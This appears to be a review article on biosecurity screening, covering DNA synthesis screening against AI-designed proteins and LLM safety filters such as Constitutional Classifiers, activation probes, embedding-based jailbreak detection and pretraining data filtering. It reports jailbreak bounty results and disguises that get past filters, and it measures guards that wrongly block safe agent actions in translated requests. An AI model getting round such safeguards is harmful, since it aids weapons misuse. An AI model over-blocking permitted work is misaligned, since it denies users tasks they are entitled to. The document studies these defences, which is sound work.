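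Design tools have continued to improve. Abel and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that AI can already produce working proteins that differ substantially from natural ones. Two months later, Wittmann and colleagues judged that current models still largely could not produce sequences different enough to defeat the patched tools, and they still relied on the NIST result. The two papers share several authors, and their claims are compatible because inventing a new working protein is easier than reproducing a particular protein's activity in a form that the screening software won't recognise. Wittmann and colleagues nevertheless expect similarity screening to become less effective as design tools improve.

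### Fixing the software before publishing

Software security researchers call a flaw a "zero-day" if the people who could fix it don't yet know about it. They normally report it privately and publish after a fix is available. Horvitz's team did the same. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, it worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers for 10 months to develop and distribute the patches, and delayed public disclosure until companies had widely adopted them.

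The team had to decide whom to tell. Jake Beal, who works for one of the software developers, describes a rule that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours could be included. Such people already knew enough that telling them added little risk.

Publication was harder, because the data that would let other scientists check the work would also show which variants had escaped. The government agencies and other experts the team consulted disagreed about how much to release. The team settled on tiered access, run by IBBIS, with the material divided into levels by how hazardous it is. Researchers have to give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved users sign an agreement before they receive any material. The arrangement includes rules for releasing material once the risk has passed,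 and Microsoft has given IBBIS an endowment to keep it running. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally accepted such a system.

Under this arrangement, most readers have to take the detection rates on trust. That drawback seems acceptable here, since a modest number of companies could install the patches and qualified researchers can still apply to check the results. The arrangement would be harder to copy for text filters, because anyone with a chatbot can find a paraphrase that gets through.

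### Screening for function

The patches improve the search for similar sequences. A more lasting solution would be to predict what a protein does and flag it if the function is dangerous, even when the sequence is unfamiliar. Abel and colleagues call this function-based screening and argue that it is feasible because working proteins are rare. These proteins have to obey common physical and chemical rules, which AI models can learn from examples.

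The software would only have to answer a narrow question, such as whether one particular kind of toxic activity can be confidently ruled out, rather than work out everything a protein does. A small specialist model could classify the protein as lacking the function, probably having it, or uncertain, and a human expert would review the order in the last two cases. Abel and colleagues would start with protein toxins, whose workings are comparatively well understood, then move on to the proteins that viruses use to enter cells. They would leave functions that depend heavily on the surroundings, such as interfering with the immune system, until later.

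Using many specialist models would increase the number of false alarms, as searching many languages does for STEAM. Abel and colleagues note that separate models may scale poorly, and suggest combining several predictions into a single profile or eventually using one general model.

Experts also have to agree on which functions are dangerous enough to flag, and nobody knows how accurate the models are on proteins unlike those in their training data. That data is itself dangerous, because a collection of altered toxins labelled by whether they still work would help people who want to cause harm. Abel and colleagues therefore propose keeping such data in secure institutions and giving DNA companies only the finished models.

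Some existing tools include some function prediction, and Abel and colleagues expect the two approaches to be used together. But in July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues reported that no screening system based on predicting function was ready for use. They think a reliable decision may also require information about the customer and the rest of the order, which a text filter often lacks.

Google DeepMind has tried marking the origin of a protein instead. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, describes the company's SynthID Bio as a proof of concept for watermarking AI-generated proteins without harming their function. A watermark can help show where a design came from, but not whether the protein is dangerous.

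### The rules in late 2026

Screening in the United States is changing from largely voluntary to a condition of public funding. On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced a 2024 framework with a national policy that requires anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), suppliers mainly vouched for themselves under the old system, but NIST will now set standards and verify the screening services. Suppliers must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

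The requirements take full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), researchers who break them can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Two bills in Congress would go further. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for mandatory screening in an open letter that FAI helped organise in June.

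Biosecurity experts have welcomed the policy, with reservations. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford as saying that the move from voluntary to verified screening is real progress. He adds that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money it needs. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considers screening necessary but only one of many measures, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

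The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American requirements may spread screening further, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American laboratories. However, *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) finds that all four still rely mainly on comparing orders with lists of known pathogens. A supplier could follow such rules and still miss a redesigned protein, so it matters a lot what the official tests contain. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screening services against AI-designed sequences as well as natural ones.

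## How can hazardous knowledge be detected when its wording is new?

No single method reliably detects hazardous knowledge in new wording, but combinations of methods now stop most attempts to get past them. The best-documented example is a filter that Anthropic built for Claude. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the filter's 2026 version and found one serious weakness. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged one exchange in 2,000. Developers can also remove hazardous text from the training data, but the model can still use the same information if someone puts it in the prompt.

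A detector that can't rely on wording has to rely on something else that stays the same when the wording changes.

| Method | What stays constant | Extra cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate everything into English, then classify it | The language | One translation per text | Poor translations, and translators that refuse or soften harmful text |
| Compare embeddings with known hazards | The text's position in a space of meanings | One embedding and a search | New hazards have no match, and innocent framing moves a text away from its match |
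| Judge what the text enables | What a reader could do with it | A run of another language model | Content that users split up or disguise |
| Read the model's activations | The model's internal representation of the subject | Almost none | Legitimate work on the same subject looks similar |
| Review the whole account | The user | Stored records and human reviewers | Users who spread their requests over several accounts |

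### Translating first

A company with a good English classifier can use it on every language by first translating each text into English, much as STEAM does to find watermarks. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, tests this on toxic comments in 17 languages. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of a translator and an English classifier beat the best classifier that read the original text. That comparison leaves out classifiers trained on the same kind of data as the test. Translation beat those classifiers in only three of the seven languages that had one.

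Translation helps less in languages with less text on the web, where it would be most useful, and when the translations are worse. A chatbot model used as a translator may also refuse to translate toxic text, which leaves the classifier with nothing to classify. Further training on translation fixed all the refusals that the study's annotators checked.

A translator can also soften a text without refusing to translate it. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) calls this "deleted toxicity" and notes that people who use translations object more to toxicity that the translator adds. Developers therefore have less reason to fix deleted toxicity, though it is the error that matters most for a safety filter. The alternative to translating first is a classifier that works directly on text in many languages, such as CREST. A classifier of this kind in *Omnilingual MT*, trained only on English and Spanish, had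 an average AUC of 0.82 across 30 languages.

These results may not apply to technical hazards. Technical terms usually have direct equivalents in other languages, whereas insults often don't, so instructions may keep their meaning in translation better than abuse does.

### Comparing with known hazards

Embedding models trained on many languages give a sentence and its translation similar vectors. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) uses this to compare prompts in any language with a fixed list of 13,811 harmful English ones. The score of a prompt x is its similarity to the closest entry c on the list:

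s(x) = max cos(x, c).

The system blocks the prompt if s(x) exceeds a threshold. This needs no training, but it can only detect hazards that resemble something on the list. It can also confuse an instruction with its opposite, because embeddings often don't distinguish the two, as Frias found.

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that updates the list automatically. The software compares each prompt with known attacks and with summaries of attack strategies, then compares the response with known harmful responses. When the response check catches something that the prompt checks missed, the software adds that prompt to the list. A version that started without examples detected 3.3% of attacks at first and 80% after processing about 90 of them.

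The fully prepared system caught every prompt built on two well-known templates, but only 70% to 77% of those from PAIR, a method that searches automatically for new prompts. A chatbot wrote the harmless prompts in the test, so the results don't show how often the system would block harmless prompts from real users.

*Reflex-Guard* (2026) trains a simple classifier on the embeddings instead of searching a list. One version wrongly flags 5.4% of harmless prompts at its default threshold. That is about a hundred times the share of real traffic that Anthropic's 2026 filter flagged, although test prompts may be harder to classify than everyday ones. Innocent framing also weakens this method by moving a harmful prompt's vector towards those of harmless prompts.

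### Judging what a text enables

Anthropic's filter has to decide whether an exchange would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the company trained the first version:

1. Staff wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemistry, the harmless kinds include explaining school chemistry, and the harmful ones include acquiring restricted chemicals.
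2. A model without safety training wrote prompts and responses for every category.
3. Software paraphrased these examples, translated them and disguised them in known ways, while keeping their labels.
4. One classifier learned to judge prompts. Another learned to judge responses as the model wrote them, so that it could stop a response partway through.

The classifiers therefore saw the same content in many forms with the same correct answer, which Pinneri and Louizos didn't have for their paraphrases.

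To measure whether an answer that got past the safeguards was useful, Sharma and colleagues had a model write a rubric for each forbidden question, listing the technical details a good answer would contain. A grader then counted how many of those details appeared in the answer, regardless of its language. This comes close to judging meaning by use, without anyone having to carry out the instructions.

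The company invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a hazardous field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

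Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), closes a gap between the two classifiers. A response can look harmless by itself if it uses a code set up in the prompt, so the new system replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the response together with the prompt. This took 50% more compute, so the team then added lighter checks that run before it. The table counts a weakness as serious if exploiting it produced answers to more than five of the test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

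| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Prompt and response read together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Internal probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

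If the previous generation added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, the new system is clearly cheaper, since it adds less than 1%. The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but they measured the previous generation's rate at 0.073%, so the real drop may be much smaller.

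Expert testers outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for the version of the filter with two classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Disguising a request makes the answers worse. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, fell from 74.2% to 49% with one of the disguises and 32.3% with another.

### Reading the model's activations

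The cheapest check in the new system is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the model computes anyway as it writes. For each token, the probability of harm is

p = s(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations from every layer, w and b are numbers learned in training, and s is the logistic function. Averaging the scores over neighbouring tokens stops a single odd word from triggering an alarm.

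Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. In the trial, the probe passed 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier, and the system averaged the two scores with nearly equal weights. The system would have refused about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the classifier.

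A probe may handle rewording better than a separate classifier does, because it uses the protected model's own internal representation of the text. It probably works less well in languages that the model represents poorly, just as refusal works less well in Tajik and Bashkir. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Using a probe requires access to the model's activations.

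### Reviewing the whole account

All of these checks can miss a project that someone splits into harmless pieces, which is why Glukhov and colleagues recommend monitoring users as well as text. Evidence that is too weak to act on in any single exchange can add up over an account's history. Suppose a sensitive probe flags 1% of an ordinary user's exchanges and 5% of the exchanges in a hazardous project. Over 200 exchanges, the ordinary user averages two flags and the project averages ten. If the company reviews accounts with seven or more flags, it will catch almost nine in ten such projects while reviewing fewer than one in 200 ordinary users.

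Anthropic found the distillation campaigns through patterns like this, but those campaigns involved millions of exchanges. Someone who needs a dozen answers leaves much less of a pattern and can spread the questions over several accounts or companies. Reviewing accounts also requires keeping people's conversations and letting staff read some of them. It can't cover models that people run on their own computers.

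### Why a 99% detection rate isn't enough

Suppose a filter catches 99% of hazardous texts in any given form, and someone tries 20 forms of the same text. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

Real misses aren't independent because they have common causes. A filter trained on little Swahili will tend to miss Swahili texts on every subject. In the extreme case, a filter catches all 20 forms of 99 out of 100 hazards and misses all 20 forms of the other one. It still catches 99% of texts on average, but the chance that some form of a given hazard gets through is only 1%.

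A disguise that works on many questions is especially dangerous because a long project needs many answers. If each disguised question had an independent 1% chance of getting through, ten in a row would almost never get through. But if one disguise works on every question, a person has to find it only once. This is why Anthropic's tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks.

False alarms add up too. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is hazardous, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of 10 million exchanges, 100 are hazardous and the filter catches 95. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so the share of alerts that are real is

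95 / (95 + 10,000) = 0.9%.

A second check helps greatly if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also caught 95% of the real cases and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless exchanges passed to it by the first check, about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain. In practice, similar classifiers are likely to wrongly flag the same harmless exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and their classifier were less correlated than those of two classifiers, which may explain why pairing the probe with a classifier worked better than pairing two classifiers.

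### Removing hazardous text before training

A developer can also try to keep the knowledge out of the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. A language model first extracted 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 relevant papers. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The strong version of the filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. The weaker version sent some or all of them to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove them. Even when the classifier checked all the data, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

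The researchers tested whether the filter recognised the material in other forms. They had a model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles, which made up 7,338 of the 10,809 hazardous documents in their test set. The list of terms caught 98.2% of the set and missed about 193 documents. Even if all the missed documents were rewrites, the list caught more than 97% of the rewrites.

However, a lecture based on a paper about a virus will usually still name the virus, so the test doesn't show whether the filter would catch an explanation in everyday words. The main training data was a collection of English web pages, so the test barely covered translation. The ordinary web pages in the test all came from documents the list had already caught, so the test couldn't reveal any that the list missed. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training against the unwanted subject, leaves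 open how much such misses matter.

Filtering clearly reduced the models' hazardous knowledge. When they had to judge each possible answer separately, the unfiltered model got 36.3% of the questions right and the strongly filtered one got 24.4%, about chance. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by less than two percentage points. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is much stronger evidence of removal than unlearning has produced.

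But when the prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it despite lacking the facts themselves, so connecting them to a search engine may defeat the filtering. Additional training called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous subjects, largely prevented models from using such passages. All the defences failed when the researchers combined further training with a passage in the prompt.

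These models are small by current standards. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

### When the same meaning can be harmless or harmful

Even a detector that judged meaning perfectly might not identify hazardous knowledge, because the same information can be used harmlessly or harmfully. A burglar could use the library notice about when to return books to work out when the building will be empty. Much hazardous knowledge also has legitimate uses. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that dangerous and legitimate science share vocabulary, concepts and explanations of cause and effect.

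*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests activation probes on 70 pairs of requests with the same subject and similar framing, where one request asks for something harmful and the other for something harmless. The probes generally separated harmful from harmless requests well, but on these pairs they missed harmful requests or blocked legitimate ones. A probe can fail even if it scores the harmful request higher in every pair. If the harmful request scores 0.9 and the harmless one 0.7 in one pair, and they score 0.6 and 0.3 in another, any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also blocks the harmless one at 0.7.

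Context can settle some of these cases. A classifier that reads the whole conversation may detect what the user plans to do, though users can lie. Otherwise the provider has to decide whom to trust, as DNA synthesis companies do when they check their customers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest making use of filtered models' weakness by giving only trusted users a database of the missing knowledge for the model to read as needed. A developer could also confine the knowledge to a small part of the model during training, then release one version with that part and one without it.

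*Mark, Don't Erase* argues for keeping hazardous knowledge in the training text. It puts a marker before the hazardous sentences and teaches the model to refuse questions about them. It reports that refusals were more precise when a model retained more knowledge of the hazardous subject, which makes sense because telling a dangerous question from a harmless one takes some expertise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that filtering, though hard to get right for such subjects, is safer while safeguards added after training remain weak. Filtering seems the better choice for a model with published weights, because anyone can train a refusal away.

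### Who bears the cost of errors

A filter can work well on average and still give speakers of some languages less protection. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that 96% of the prompts Llama Guard 3 flagged in one multilingual test were harmful, but the filter caught only 58% of all the harmful prompts. In a second test, it caught 29%. *SingGuard* warns that guards which flag too little outside English can still look accurate.

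Other guards make the opposite mistake and block safe actions when a request is translated. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) studied 19 guards that approve or block an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email. They translated only the user's request. Nemotron 3.5, a mid-sized open model, blocked an extra 4.7% of safe actions when the request was in German and 5.0% when it was in Amharic. For frontier models, the share of safe actions blocked changed by about one percentage point at most.

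If a guard flagged an extra 5% of safe actions, it would interrupt about 40% of tasks with ten such actions, assuming the errors were independent. But errors tend to cluster. For example, one Turkish instruction raised the share of actions that another guard blocked from 12% to 92%, so that user could hardly have finished the task. A company could raise the threshold for languages with too many false alarms, but the guard would then miss more real hazards in those languages, and only a better guard would reduce both kinds of error.

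### What a sound test would include

Demirkiran and Ernstberger's experiment is a good model for testing any filter against rewording. They first checked that the meaning had stayed the same, using models from two companies to judge every rewritten request and a person to read all 580 of the original set. AI judges need checking in each language. When Zhang and colleagues compared theirs with two human reviewers, agreement (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) averaged 0.96 in English but only 0.73 in Chinese and Bengali, though the samples were small. For hazardous instructions, testers could use a rubric like Anthropic's to check that a rewrite keeps every important detail.

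A guard's verdicts can also vary for reasons unrelated to language. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran the cloud-hosted guards three times and added a placebo version in which only the spacing changed. As another control, they withheld the user's request. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict with and without the request in all 3,660 comparisons, so its perfect consistency across languages shows only that the request didn't affect its decisions.

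The results should include the worst case as well as the average. A tester can report the share of all rewrites that the filter caught and the share of hazards for which it caught every rewrite. The second figure will fall as the number of rewrites per hazard rises, so it means little without that number. Some of the languages and styles tested should be absent from the filter's training data, as pirate talk was for Pinneri and Louizos, because the next disguise will probably be new to the filter too.

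A filter could pass a test made up only of hazardous texts by blocking everything, so each hazardous text needs a similar harmless one for comparison. For BabelSafe, Zhao and colleagues reversed the intent of harmful requests with small changes. They also had a model rewrite 1,000 harmful responses as safe ones with the same length, tone and level of detail. Human annotators agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average, so some of a filter's apparent errors on these texts will be cases where people disagree too. The test set also leaves out some of the hardest cases, because Zhao and colleagues kept only texts on which at least four of five AI models agreed.

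Testing what a model knows requires a comparison model that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models come close to meeting that requirement for WMDP's biology questions. The strongly filtered model still scored 39.9% on the full set, compared with 52.8% for the unfiltered one, so the 25% expected from guessing is a poor baseline. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three models correctly answered 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question.

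Suppose an unlearning method lowered the unfiltered model's score to 45%. The model would keep (45 − 25) / (52.8 − 25), or 72%, of its original advantage over guessing, and (45 − 39.9) / (52.8 − 39.9), or 40%, of its original advantage over the filtered model. The filtered model may have learned a little from documents that the filter missed, so the true figure could lie between the two. Few groups can afford to make this comparison for a large model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their small models under a computing contract worth $476,000.
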